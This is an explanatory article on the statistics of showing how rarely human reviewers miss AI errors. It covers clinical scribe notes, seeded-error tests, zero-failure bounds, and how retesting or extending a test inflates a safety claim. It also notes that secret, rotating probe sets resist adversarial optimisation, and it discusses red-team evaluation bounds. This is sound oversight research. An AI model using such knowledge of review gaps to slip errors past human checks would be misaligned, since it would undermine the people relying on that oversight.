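# How small a miss rate can be demonstrated for human review of AI output

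## What is claimed when human review is credited with catching AI errors

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anybody acts on it. For example, a doctor reads and signs a consultation note that software drafted from a recording, a lawyer checks a generated brief, or an engineer approves a code change. Rules often require this check. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (ACSQHC, 2025) tells clinicians to review every note from an ambient scribe, which is software that listens to a consultation and writes it up. It also warns them about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output as accurate and complete.

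Safety cases also rely on human review. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the AI makes mistakes, the case will usually depend on the reviewer to catch them, and that dependence is eventually expressed as a probability of failure. Process engineers already assign such probabilities to plant operators. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) works through a layer-of-protection analysis, which multiplies the failure probabilities of successive safeguards: 1 in 100 for the control system, 1 in 10 for the operator who should step in, 1 in 100 for the automatic safety system and 1 in 100 for a manual shutdown. The product is 1 in 10 million. The operator's 1 in 10 is a generic assumed value, not one measured on that plant's operators.

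Several different quantities are called "the reviewer's miss rate", and how much evidence a figure needs depends on which one it measures.

### Joint failure

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI system to draft 100,000 consultation notes a year, and a clinician reviews each draft before it enters the patient's record. In this example, 1% of the drafts contain an error that could hurt someone, such as a missing allergy or a wrong dose, and the group claims in its safety case that its clinicians miss at most 1% of those drafts. These figures are invented round numbers.

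Harm occurs only if the draft is wrong and the clinician signs it anyway. The AI error rate, *p*, is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong in the way that matters. The conditional miss probability, *m*, is the probability that the reviewer passes an output, given that the AI got it wrong, so how the clinician treats the 99,000 sound drafts does not affect *m*. A joint failure, in which the AI errs and the reviewer passes the error, has probability *p* × *m*.

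Counting shows why. Of 100,000 drafts, 1,000 are wrong. If clinicians miss 1% of those, 10 errors a year go unnoticed. If review caught nothing at all, the figure would be 1,000. The claimed bound on *m*, written *b* and here equal to 1%, is therefore worth up to 990 caught errors a year. And since *m* cannot exceed 1, the probability of joint failure can never exceed *p*: the most useless reviewer imaginable leaves the AI's own error rate in place. (A reviewer can also spoil a good draft, but that is a separate harm.)

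This multiplication does not assume that the AI's errors and the reviewer's lapses are unrelated. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), on autonomous systems that stop at human checkpoints, contains the same calculation in general form. If a stretch of work comes out wrong with probability at most 1 − *s*, and the person at the checkpoint corrects a result that is still wrong with probability at least *q*, then uncorrected failure has probability at most (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*). The difficulty is that *q* has to hold for the results the system actually gets wrong.

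Real values of *p* depend heavily on what counts as an error. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites hallucinations in 1.47% of AI-written clinical summaries and omissions in 3.45%, rates that are easy to overlook in single notes but add up over a year. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report a census of 565 notes from three commercial scribes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes, or 24.8% excluding invented identity details and dates. A value of 1% is therefore on the low side, and fits only a narrow definition of a harmful error.

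### Errors from somewhere else

People are more likely to have a figure for the baseline miss rate, *u*, which is the reviewer's miss rate on errors that did not come from the AI. The hospital group could measure it by giving its clinicians notes with mistakes that junior doctors made or an examiner inserted.

The dependence ratio, ρ, relates the two rates and equals *m* divided by *u*. A value of 1 means that the AI's errors are as easy to catch as any others, and a value above 1 means that they are harder. The ratio can fall below 1 if the AI tends to make mistakes that this reviewer spots easily. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) defines ρ for software that AI models write, defend and test, as the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws divided by its miss rate on independently seeded flaws. Ghanem argues that independence is a property of the builder and checker as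 a pair. The same clinician, for example, may be a good check on one scribe and a poor one on another. Ghanem therefore wants ρ measured separately for each class of flaw and again whenever the model changes, but proposes this measurement without carrying it out.

### Three claims that sound alike

"The reviewer misses 1% of errors" is a claim about *u*. "The reviewer misses 1% of this AI's errors" is a claim about *m*. "One output in 10,000 is wrong and passed" is a claim about *p* × *m*. In the hospital example all three can be true together, and then 10 errors a year get through. But they come apart easily. Here is what happens if *u* really is 1% and only ρ varies:

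| Baseline miss rate *u* | Dependence ratio ρ | Conditional miss probability *m* | Unnoticed errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 10 |
| 1% | 5 | 5% | 50 |
| 1% | 20 | 20% | 200 |
| 1% | 100 | 100% | 1,000 |

A test of *u*, however large and careful, cannot tell the hospital which row it is in.

The claim about *m* is also incomplete, because the yearly count can't be calculated from it without *p*. If 30% of the drafts were wrong, roughly the rate in the scribe census, a reviewer who missed only 1% of the wrong drafts would still let 300 through.

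The claim about joint failure is the one that matters to patients, but an AI that errs once in 10,000 drafts satisfies it even if the clinician signs every draft unread. Evidence for the claim can come from a low *p*, a low *m*, or some of each. If *p* is fixed at 1%, however, review must reduce the failure rate by the remaining factor of 100.

*m* is usually the hard one. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal AI, calls the rate at which incorrect output is caught the most critical, and argues that review can hardly catch omissions. A reader can look up a fabricated citation, but nothing on the page points to a controlling case that the draft left out. Whether this holds outside law is less clear. In an experiment on physicians cited by Fox and colleagues, the reviewers caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

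### When *u* stands in for *m*

The usual mistake is to multiply the AI's error rate by the reviewer's overall miss rate. For example, Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, defends imperfect AI assistants as a second check for laboratory hazards, and supposes a researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 70%. Radpour's table puts joint failure at 6%, which is 20% times 30%. This is correct only if the researcher misses 20% of *the hazards the AI missed*. If the researcher missed half of those, joint failure would be 15%, with both overall detection rates unchanged.

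Radpour identifies people deferring uncritically to wrong AI output as the most dangerous case, and argues that an AI in an advisory role will mostly avoid it. That may be true, but the 6% is a projection that makes no allowance for this danger, and a reader who takes the figure from the table alone will not see the caveat.

The multiplication assumes independence. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for the European Space Agency, defines two events as independent if learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. For review, this means that learning the AI got this note wrong would not change the probability that the clinician will slip on it. Researchers quite often assume something like this. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) assumes, for simplicity, that human and AI errors are independent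 given the true answer. It argues that this is most plausible on easy cases and notes that earlier human–AI work made similar assumptions. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) ties a closely related condition to an idealised setting in which neither party sees the other's output before producing its own. A reviewer, by definition, sees the AI's output. Even without that, some cases are hard for everybody, so nobody can take independence for granted.

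*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) shows how far apart a general rate and a conditional rate can be. Panels of three people answered 3,957 questions on safety-related tasks and were wrong 37.5% of the time. On the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model had got wrong, where a human check was needed, they were wrong 63.3% of the time, and this rose to 79.4% when raters could see three candidate answers from the model. These percentages do not transfer to the hospital, because the panels were answering questions rather than reviewing finished output, the researchers had deliberately picked tasks on which models do badly, and they could not establish that raters were randomly assigned to conditions. The direction of the gap is still worrying.

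The physician experiment comes closer to actual review. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. At that rate, about 670 of the 1,000 errors in the hospital example would go through, compared with 10 in the safety case. The figure only approximates *m* for a working system, because four drafts is a very small set and Fox and colleagues describe the errors as planted. It also does not measure ρ, because nobody gave the same physicians erroneous replies from a human colleague, and perhaps they would have missed two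 thirds of those as well.

### What it takes to measure one of these rates

Each of these quantities is a probability, and the evidence for it comes from trials. A random trial is one run of a process with a chance outcome, like one toss of a coin. For *m*, one trial is one wrong draft going to a clinician, who either catches the error or misses it, so only the 1,000 wrong drafts among the 100,000 the hospital reviews each year count as trials. The simple statistics assume that the chance of a miss is the same on every trial and that one outcome doesn't influence the next.

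The miss rate depends on which wrong drafts are counted, so a claim about it needs an operational profile, which is the mix of cases, with their frequencies, that the system meets in real use. The idea comes from software testing. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) treats the inputs to a working program as random draws in which some inputs are more likely than others, and selects test cases in the same proportions. Failures in the test then occur about as often as they will in service.

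For human review the profile matters at least as much. Suppose that 900 of the hospital's 1,000 errors fall in short routine consultations, where the clinician remembers the conversation and misses 1% of errors, and 100 fall in long complicated ones, where the clinician misses half. Clinicians then miss 9 + 50 = 59 errors, so *m* is 5.9%. If the group opens a clinic for complicated patients and the 1,000 errors now split evenly between the two kinds of consultation, the misses rise to 5 + 250 = 255 and *m* to 25.5%, though no clinician has become worse at either kind. A test on routine notes alone would have given 1% in both cases. A value of *m* without a profile is hardly a claim, and the profile should arguably also cover the reviewer's conditions, such as queue length and time of night.

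*From Process to Evidence* contains the objection that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document, because it is a particular piece of writing and not a sample from a space of writings. That seems right when someone is vouching for a single document, since a 1% miss rate does not establish that this one is sound. But *p* and *m* describe a stream of cases, and similar cases recur with some frequency, at least in a hospital. A law firm whose matters have little in common would have more trouble applying them. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes the related demand that any assessment state both the intended use and what counts as a failure, since users will differ on both.

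The last concept is the upper confidence limit. The share of misses seen in trials is the best estimate of the true miss rate, but it can easily be too low by chance. A 95% upper limit is a higher figure, calculated so that if the whole test were repeated many times, the limit would equal or exceed the true rate at least 95 times in 100. For one program under test, Musa and Ackerman found a most likely failure rate of about 0.85 per hour of processor time, but were prepared to state with 95% certainty only that the rate was "not greater than 1.467". The 95% describes how often the method works, not the probability that this particular program, or a particular clinician, is below the limit. Stating that probability also requires a belief about the rate held before the test.

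Safety cases for AI already use such limits. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers the evaluation of tenders by an AI and a human together, and gives an observed inconsistency rate of 2.8%, which is below a threshold of 5% with 95% confidence. The statistics have the right form, but they measure inconsistency, and two evaluators who make the same mistake are consistent, so the 2.8% does not estimate *m*. To support its claim, the hospital group would need an upper limit on *m* of 1% or less, based on the kinds of errors its scribe makes, in the proportions in which they occur. Even if its clinicians missed none, they would have to review a few hundred such errors to bring the limit down that far.

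## What a record with no misses proves

The figure of a few hundred errors comes from a short calculation. Suppose the hospital group's clinicians review *n* wrong drafts and catch the error in every one. They may never miss errors, or they may miss one now and then and have been lucky. The zero-failure bound is the upper confidence limit on the miss rate after such a record, roughly the highest miss rate at which luck could still plausibly explain the record.

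If clinicians miss a share *b* of errors, they catch any one error with probability 1 − *b*. Provided that the trials are independent, they catch *n* in a row with probability (1 − *b*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1%, this comes to 0.90 for 10 errors, 0.37 for 100 and just under 0.05 for 299. Clinicians who miss 1% would therefore get through 299 errors without a miss less than one time in 20, and clinicians who miss more would manage it less often still. Statisticians by convention treat one chance in 20 as small enough to set a possibility aside. The number of clean trials needed is then the solution of

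(1 − *b*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *b*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For *b* = 0.01 the division gives 298.07, and rounding up to a whole trial gives 299.

By the rule of three, the upper limit after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*, which is easy to work out in your head. The rule follows because ln 0.05 is −2.996, or nearly −3, and ln(1 − *b*) is very nearly −*b* for small *b*, so *n* is about 3/*b*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends the rule for *n* above 30, but it is also quite accurate below that. After 20 clean trials, it gives 15%, compared with an exact limit of 14%.

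The rule is useful because the usual textbook interval, an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, has zero width when the count is zero. According to *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals when the number of observed events* (1997), clinical studies with no adverse events commonly reported no interval.

Louis published the result in 1981, but Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) popularized it in an article for doctors, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell its main example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. In the example, radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. They give a new agent to 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the new agent's reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8%, which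 is 12 times the old agent's known rate. The old agent would also have about a 78% chance of causing no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the clean record gives little reason to switch.

Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limit ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100 across the series. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events* that if none of *n* patients had the event, three of the next *n* quite possibly will. For the hospital group, 299 errors without a miss are compatible with three misses in the next 299, or about 10 in a year's 1,000 errors, which is the number the safety case allows.

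### The number of clean trials for a given claim

The table gives the fewest trials, all without a miss, needed to bring the upper limit down to the claimed bound. For a claim about *m*, each trial is a draft that the AI got wrong.

| Claimed bound *b* | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (1 in 10) | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 (1 in 100) | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 | 4,603 |
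| 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 | 46,050 |

With no misses, the number of trials needed is about 3 divided by the bound at 95% confidence and 4.6 divided by the bound at 99%. Making the bound ten times smaller therefore takes ten times as many trials, while going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 50% more. People who want a more impressive claim may raise the confidence level because it takes fewer extra trials, but a 1% bound at 99% confidence doesn't show that the miss rate is below 0.1%.

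People use the same arithmetic to certify other systems by counting failures. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate it for safety functions that act on demand. Showing a failure probability of at most 1 in 100 takes about 300 demands without a failure at 95% confidence, and about 460 at 99%. *CORE-RL* (2026), on control policies that software learns by trial and error, requires about 45 runs without a failure to certify a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the arithmetic to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from an AI model. A model that gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, has an upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174, on its rate of harmful answers. Kaur argues that a laboratory should publish that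 figure instead of reporting that it observed no harmful outputs.

The table puts the whole 5% on one side because a safety case needs only an upper limit on the miss rate. A two-sided 95% interval normally puts 2.5% at each end, which raises the multiplier from 3 to about 3.7 and the number of clean trials needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 368. Some papers mix the two. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a study of a device for very ill patients, calls its limits two-sided but calculates them as 3/*n*. The difference is small, but it matters when comparing two safety cases that both quote "95%".

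### When the reviewer misses one or two

Real reviewers miss things, and a single miss does not make a test worthless. The standard method for any number of misses is the Clopper–Pearson limit, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It asks the same question as before with a slightly different event: at what true miss rate would a record *this good or better* turn up only 5% of the time? After one miss in *n* trials, "this good or better" means no misses or exactly one, so the equation becomes

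(1 − *b*)ⁿ + *n* × *b* × (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

The first term is the chance of no misses. The second is the chance of exactly one miss, which could fall on any of the *n* trials. For small *b* the solution is about 4.7/*n*, and the same reasoning gives about 6.3/*n* for two misses. If the hospital's clinicians miss one of 299 errors, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and a second miss raises it to 2.1%. They would need a test of 473 errors to support the 1% claim with one miss.

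Statisticians call these limits exact. Scholz (2007) defines the term for rare events to mean that the lowest probability of the limit covering the true rate, across all possible true rates, equals the stated confidence level. At some true rates, a 95% limit covers the true rate more than 95% of the time, so it errs on the side of caution. "Exact" describes only the calculation, and an exact limit can still come from trials that didn't resemble real work.

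### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the method, not the particular clinicians, so a clean test does not show that the claim is 95% likely to be true. Specialists make this mistake too, as when Ladkin and Littlewood explain 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the safety condition holds.

A claim supported at 95% confidence can have much less than a 95% chance of being true. Suppose 1,000 hospital groups all claim a miss rate below 1%, and each tests its clinicians on 299 errors. The true miss rate is 1.1% in 950 of the groups and 0.1% in the other 50. A group has a 3.7% chance of recording no misses at the higher rate and a 74% chance at the lower one, so about 35 of the 950 and 37 of the 50 record none. All 72 can truthfully report an upper limit of 1% at 95% confidence, but for nearly half of them the claim is false. The method worked as designed, because fewer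 than 5% of the groups with false claims passed. The share of false claims among the groups that pass also depends on how many groups had good clinicians to begin with, which the method does not measure.

Ladkin and Littlewood's reading would be about right for someone who began by thinking every miss rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Winkler and colleagues show that this starting belief leads to a limit of 3/(*n* + 1), almost identical to the rule of three. But they point out that the belief puts half the probability on miss rates above 50%, which is seldom sensible.

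Another way to weigh a clean record is to compare how probable it is under two miss rates. Clinicians who miss 0.5% of errors will catch all 299 errors in a test 22% of the time, and clinicians who miss 1% will do so 5% of the time. The clean record is therefore about 4.5 times as likely at the lower miss rate, which is moderate evidence for that rate but well short of proof. Kaur makes this ratio the main measure of what a clean test is worth. For these two rates, a ratio of 10 requires 458 trials without a miss, and a ratio of 100 requires 915.

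The 1% limit is an upper bound, and the hospital's best estimate after a clean run is lower. Using the limit as if it were the rate in a further calculation can understate a risk. Winkler and colleagues took up the subject after the newborn daughter of one of them became the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, following about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate was at most 3 in 13,000. Using that limit as the rate gave a 1.8% probability that the baby had the disorder, while their own estimate of the rate gave 5.3%. The limit gave a lower probability because a positive result is weaker evidence of the disorder when false positives are more common.

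The same mistake can distort the dependence ratio ρ, because its denominator is the baseline miss rate *u*. Suppose the clinicians miss 5% of the AI's errors and none of 299 errors from other sources. Dividing 5% by 1%, the upper limit on the baseline, gives a ρ of 5, but if the true baseline is 0.1%, ρ is 50.

### How often a good reviewer fails the test

The test protects patients from an unjustified claim, but it can also fail clinicians who deserve to pass. Suppose the group's clinicians miss one error in 300, a third of the claimed bound. They would get through 299 errors without a miss only about 37% of the time, so nearly two tests in three would fail to support the true claim.

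For the clinicians to have a 90% chance of no misses, their true miss rate *m* must be about 0.035%, from (1 − *m*)²⁹⁹ = 0.9. That is roughly 1/28 of the bound. At the hospital, which has 1,000 wrong drafts a year, it means one missed error in nearly three years, while the safety case allows 10 a year. A zero-failure test is therefore practical mainly for groups whose true miss rate is far below the rate they claim. A group whose rate is only somewhat below it will probably fail.

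Kaur's calculations show the same effect. A model that gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time has a 59.4% chance of getting through the 520 AdvBench prompts without one. If its developer claims a rate below 0.1%, that chance is far too high, and Kaur calls it the probability of false certification. But if the developer claims only a rate below 0.57%, which is what 520 clean prompts can support, the model is well within the claim and will still fail the test about two times in five by giving at least one harmful answer.

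Clinicians whose miss rate is well below the claimed limit are more likely to pass a larger test that allows a few misses. Passing any of the tests in the next table supports the same claim, a miss rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence. The last column gives the chance that clinicians who miss one error in 300 will pass.

| Misses allowed | Errors in the test | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 37% |
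| 1 | 473 | 53% |
| 2 | 628 | 65% |
| 3 | 773 | 74% |
| 7 | 1,312 | 92% |

The test with the smallest sample of errors is thus the one that a good group is most likely to fail. For these clinicians to have a 92% chance of passing, the hospital needs 1,312 errors, more than its scribe produces in a year. The number needed also rises steeply as the true miss rate nears the bound. *CORE-RL* reports the same pattern in its own tests, where the number of runs grows rapidly once the observed failure rate approaches the threshold.

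A failed test is therefore weak evidence against the reviewer. A result of one miss in 299 does not support the claim that the miss rate is below 1%, but the observed rate, about a third of one percent, is still well under that. The test was too small to show whether the true rate is also under 1%.

### Choosing the pass mark before the test

A larger test can allow for misses only if the hospital chose that test beforehand. Suppose the hospital planned a test of 299 errors that allowed no misses, and a clinician misses the 210th. The hospital can still finish the 299 and report the result. If there are no more misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1.6%. The 95% confidence level still holds because the size of the test did not depend on the results.

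The hospital cannot extend the test to 473 errors after a miss and then report it as a test that always allowed one miss. Clinicians who miss exactly 1% of errors have about a 5% chance of wrongly passing the test in any one row of the table, but they get another chance each time the hospital moves down a row after too many misses. If the hospital extends the test once, from 299 errors to 473, their chance of passing at one stage or the other is 7.6%. If it extends the test twice more, to 628 and then 773, the chance is nearly 11%, more than double what the safety case states.

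Starting again from scratch is worse. Clinicians who miss 1% of errors have about a 5% chance of a clean run on any one attempt, but about a 51% chance of at least one clean run in 14 fresh attempts. Retraining them between attempts might help, but if it doesn't, each new attempt has the same 5% chance of a clean run.

In the limiting case, the hospital keeps testing until a clean run appears, restarting the count after every miss. Clinicians who miss 1% of errors will then reach 299 consecutive catches after about 1,900 errors on average, having missed about 19. Clinicians who miss 2% will also get there, after about 21,000 errors on average. Any reviewer who catches some errors will eventually succeed, so a clean run found this way rules out no miss rate below 100%. The safety case could still truthfully include the sentence "299 consecutive errors without a miss", and a reader could distinguish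 this from the result of an honest test only by knowing the test plan and the full record, including abandoned attempts.

For this reason Kaur wants evaluators to register their target rates, sampling and decision criteria before anyone decides on deployment. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, does this on a small scale. In a control group of 20 components where the evaluator should have found nothing, it raised no false alarms. The exact upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 13.9%, so the test passed under the 20% tolerance set in advance. With a tolerance of 10%, the same result would have failed. Twenty trials can't support a strong claim, but setting the tolerance first meant that no one could adjust it to fit the result.

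Fixing everything in advance can waste effort, since a hospital may spend months on a test whose outcome is plain early on. *CORE-RL* suggests adding trials only while the early results leave certification within reach. This is a sensible way to save effort, but the ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit assumes that the number of trials did not depend on the results, so the design has to allow for each look at the data. Ladkin and Littlewood point to stopping rules that Littlewood and Wright worked out for software testing in 1997. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses an anytime-valid bound, a limit whose guarantee holds simultaneously at every point in the test, so the tester may stop at any time. This limit is somewhat wider than one for a fixed number of trials, but it shrinks at a similar pace as trials accumulate.

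A cruder method divides the 5% among the planned looks. If the hospital wants four chances to stop, each gets 1.25%, and stopping at the first requires 437 errors without a miss instead of 299.

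## Waiting for AI errors, or planting them

All the sample sizes so far, from 299 to 1,312, are numbers of drafts that the AI got wrong. The hospital group cannot choose when these drafts appear, and in ordinary use they are mixed in with a much larger number of sound ones. A sound draft gives no information about *m*, because a clinician will sign it whether they check every line or don't read it at all.

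### The price of waiting

If 1% of drafts are wrong, the group's clinicians have to review about 29,900 drafts before they have met 299 errors. In general, *N* outputs contain about *p* × *N* errors, and bounding *m* at *b* takes about 3/*b* errors without a miss, so the number of outputs needed is

*N* ≈ 3/(*p* × *b*).

Bounding joint failure directly takes almost the same number of drafts. In that test every draft is a trial, a failure is a draft that is both wrong and signed, and the claimed bound is *p* × *b*, or 1 in 10,000. The rule of three again gives 3/(*p* × *b*) drafts, and the exact calculation gives 29,956 instead of 29,900.

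The clinicians review the drafts anyway, so the extra work is finding the errors they missed. Their corrections show which errors they caught, but a signed note with a missed error looks like any other. To show that they missed none, somebody has to compare every signed note with the recording of the consultation. *For the record*, a review of ambient voice software in healthcare, cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, checking 29,900 drafts would take about 2,240 hours, more than a year of one person's full-time work.

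Counting the clinicians' edits is not a reliable way to measure AI errors. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that a lack of edits may mean that the model was accurate or that the reviewer hardly looked. An edit does not prove an AI error either. The same article cites a study of AI models that extracted hospital quality data, in which human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between the models and the human abstractors.

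If the scribe improves and *p* falls to 0.1%, the hospital needs 299,000 drafts, about three years' worth. The table shows what a year of 100,000 drafts can establish at different error rates, if the clinicians miss nothing and somebody checks every draft.

| AI error rate *p* | Wrong drafts in a year | Upper limit on *m* after a clean year | Time needed to show *m* ≤ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.3% | under 4 months |
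| 0.1% | 100 | 3% | 3 years |
| 0.01% | 10 | 26% | 30 years |

The fewer errors an AI makes, the less we can learn from its use about how well people review it. Patients are still better off in the lower rows, since joint failure can never exceed *p*. But a safety case may claim credit for both factors, for example by multiplying a *p* of 0.01% by an *m* of 1% to reach one failure in a million. At that *p*, a perfect year of review supports only the claim that clinicians catch about three quarters of the AI's errors, while the calculation assumes they catch 99%.

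### Seeding errors

A seeded error is a known error that a tester puts into the reviewer's queue. It is "replayed" if the AI once made it and "planted" if people made it up. Every seeded case is a trial, so the test needs about 3/*b* cases whatever *p* is. The hospital needs 299 drafts, rather than the 29,900 it would need by waiting for real errors, or the 299,000 with the better scribe. The tester also knows which drafts are wrong, so nobody has to search for the misses. At 4.5 minutes each, the 299 drafts take clinicians about 22 hours to review.

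Researchers can calculate a miss rate for planted errors because they know how many they planted. Ghanem cites the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which automated systems found 54 of the 63 synthetic vulnerabilities in the competition's software, or 86%. The systems also found 18 previously unknown real flaws. No one can calculate the detection rate for real flaws, because no one knows how many the systems overlooked.

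Airports have long tested their baggage screeners this way. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

A hospital would probably have to alter real cases, as airports do. Testers can give a radiologist a scan under a fictitious name, because radiologists reading screening scans work from images. But a clinician would know at once if a note described a consultation that never happened. The tester would therefore have to change a genuine draft and make sure that the change never reached the patient's record. Testers could reuse an old AI error only by making the same kind of error in a new draft. For example, if the scribe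 once left out a penicillin allergy, the tester could delete an allergy from one of today's drafts.

Replayed errors measure *m* for the errors in the hospital's collection, which includes only past errors that somebody found. Planted errors did not come from the AI, so they measure only the baseline miss rate, *u*, which alone does not bound *m*.

### Ghanem's protocol

Ghanem's proposal for measuring the dependence ratio, ρ, uses both errors made by the AI under test and errors the tester plants independently of it. The tester assembles a probe set of cases with known flaws of both kinds, covering every class of fault that matters, along with matched controls, which are similar cases without flaws. The tester estimates the AI's error rate from the AI's own outputs, and the reviewer's baseline miss rate from only the planted cases, so that the AI's errors do not affect the baseline.

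Controls are needed because a reviewer who rejects everything never misses an error. Suppose a clinician catches all 299 seeded errors but also "corrects" 40% of the sound drafts. The zero-failure bound on that clinician's miss rate is 1%, the same as for a colleague who leaves sound drafts alone, and the difference between them shows up only in their results on the controls. Matching the controls to the seeded drafts keeps clinicians from spotting the seeded ones by length or format.

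Ghanem wants ρ reported with a confidence interval for each fault class, because a reviewer can be independent of the AI on one kind of flaw and correlated with it on another. Each class then needs its own miss rates, which multiplies the number of errors required. If the hospital divides 299 errors evenly among ten classes and its clinicians miss none, the upper limit on the miss rate for each class is about 9.5%. A 1% limit for every class takes 299 errors in each, or 2,990 in all.

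Ghanem also wants a new measurement after every model change, so waiting for natural errors won't work if the model changes often. If a vendor updated its scribe every three months, the scribe would make about 250 errors between updates, fewer than the 299 that a clean test needs. The hospital could run the whole test in a week with seeded errors, though the replayed ones would come from the previous version.

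Ghanem adds that testers should keep the probe set secret and rotate it, since an adversary who learns its contents can optimise against it. Secrecy and rotation matter with clinicians too, even though they are not adversaries, because they talk to each other and a seeded error cannot test someone who has already heard about it.

### Whether seeds are as hard to spot as real errors

To generalize from a clean seeded test to real use, the hospital has to assume that its seeded errors are as hard to spot as the errors nobody has found. Replayed errors taken from clinicians' own corrections are probably easier to spot, because a clinician caught every one of them.

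In the earlier example of two kinds of consultation, clinicians miss 1% of 900 errors in routine notes and half of 100 errors in complicated ones, so *m* is 5.9%. Their corrections would supply 891 errors from routine notes and 50 from complicated ones. If the hospital replayed errors in those proportions, the clinicians would miss about 3.6%. The test would understate the miss rate by more than a third, and using more seeds would not reduce this bias.

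One remedy is to include errors that were found some other way. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists with 50 mammograms that showed cancer. A radiologist had originally read some of these as normal, a year or two before screening detected the cancer, although it was visible in hindsight. A hospital could similarly include errors found through a complaint or an independent audit.

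With planted errors, the tester decides how hard the test is. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors among the ratings that a system of AI agents gave to teaching videos, then asked experts to check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, so the overall 44% depends on how many errors of each size the researchers planted.

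The *EduPanel* experiment and the physician experiment by Biro and colleagues are two of the few that have planted errors in AI output for human reviewers. In both, people missed more than half of the errors. *EduPanel* also shows that the tester has to define a catch carefully, because the experts often disagreed with a wrong AI rating without then changing their own. At the hospital, a clinician who feels uneasy about a dose but signs the note anyway has let the error through, so only a correction should count as a catch.

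Made-up errors can also read oddly. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewers of scientific papers on contradictions that a language model had generated and inserted into the papers. The researchers warned that unnatural wording might make these easier to recognise than genuine errors. Human raters who judged 50 of them gave lower marks for how well the text flowed from sentence to sentence.

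Omissions are a particular worry because they leave nothing on the page to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors and all of them together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions. The study did not test human reviewers, and Litvak notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with the errors in real papers. But *For the record* also reports that omissions may be especially hard for clinicians to find in AI-drafted notes. A hospital that plants mostly wrong doses, which are easy to invent, may therefore underestimate its reviewers' miss rate.

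### Whether reviewers recognise the seeds

A reviewer who recognises a seed as a test item will catch it without having to spot the error. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, examined this at a European airport. They interviewed nine screeners about what gave the projected threats away, then had 51 others rate 600 of the airport's projected images.

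The screeners rated 34% of the images as unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or was tilted at an angle that nothing else in the bag shared. Others showed a scene that no attacker would create, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share rated unrealistic was 65% when the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it projected the threat onto a bag.

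Screeners at this airport reported 88% of the projected threats, and Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that this figure probably overstates how many real threats they would find. If the screeners caught every unrealistic image, all their misses were among the other 66% of images, and they missed 18% of those, compared with 12% overall. The researchers still think the scores are good for comparing screeners, because people who do well on projected threats also do well in a certification test. The scores are less suitable for a safety case, which needs an absolute rate.

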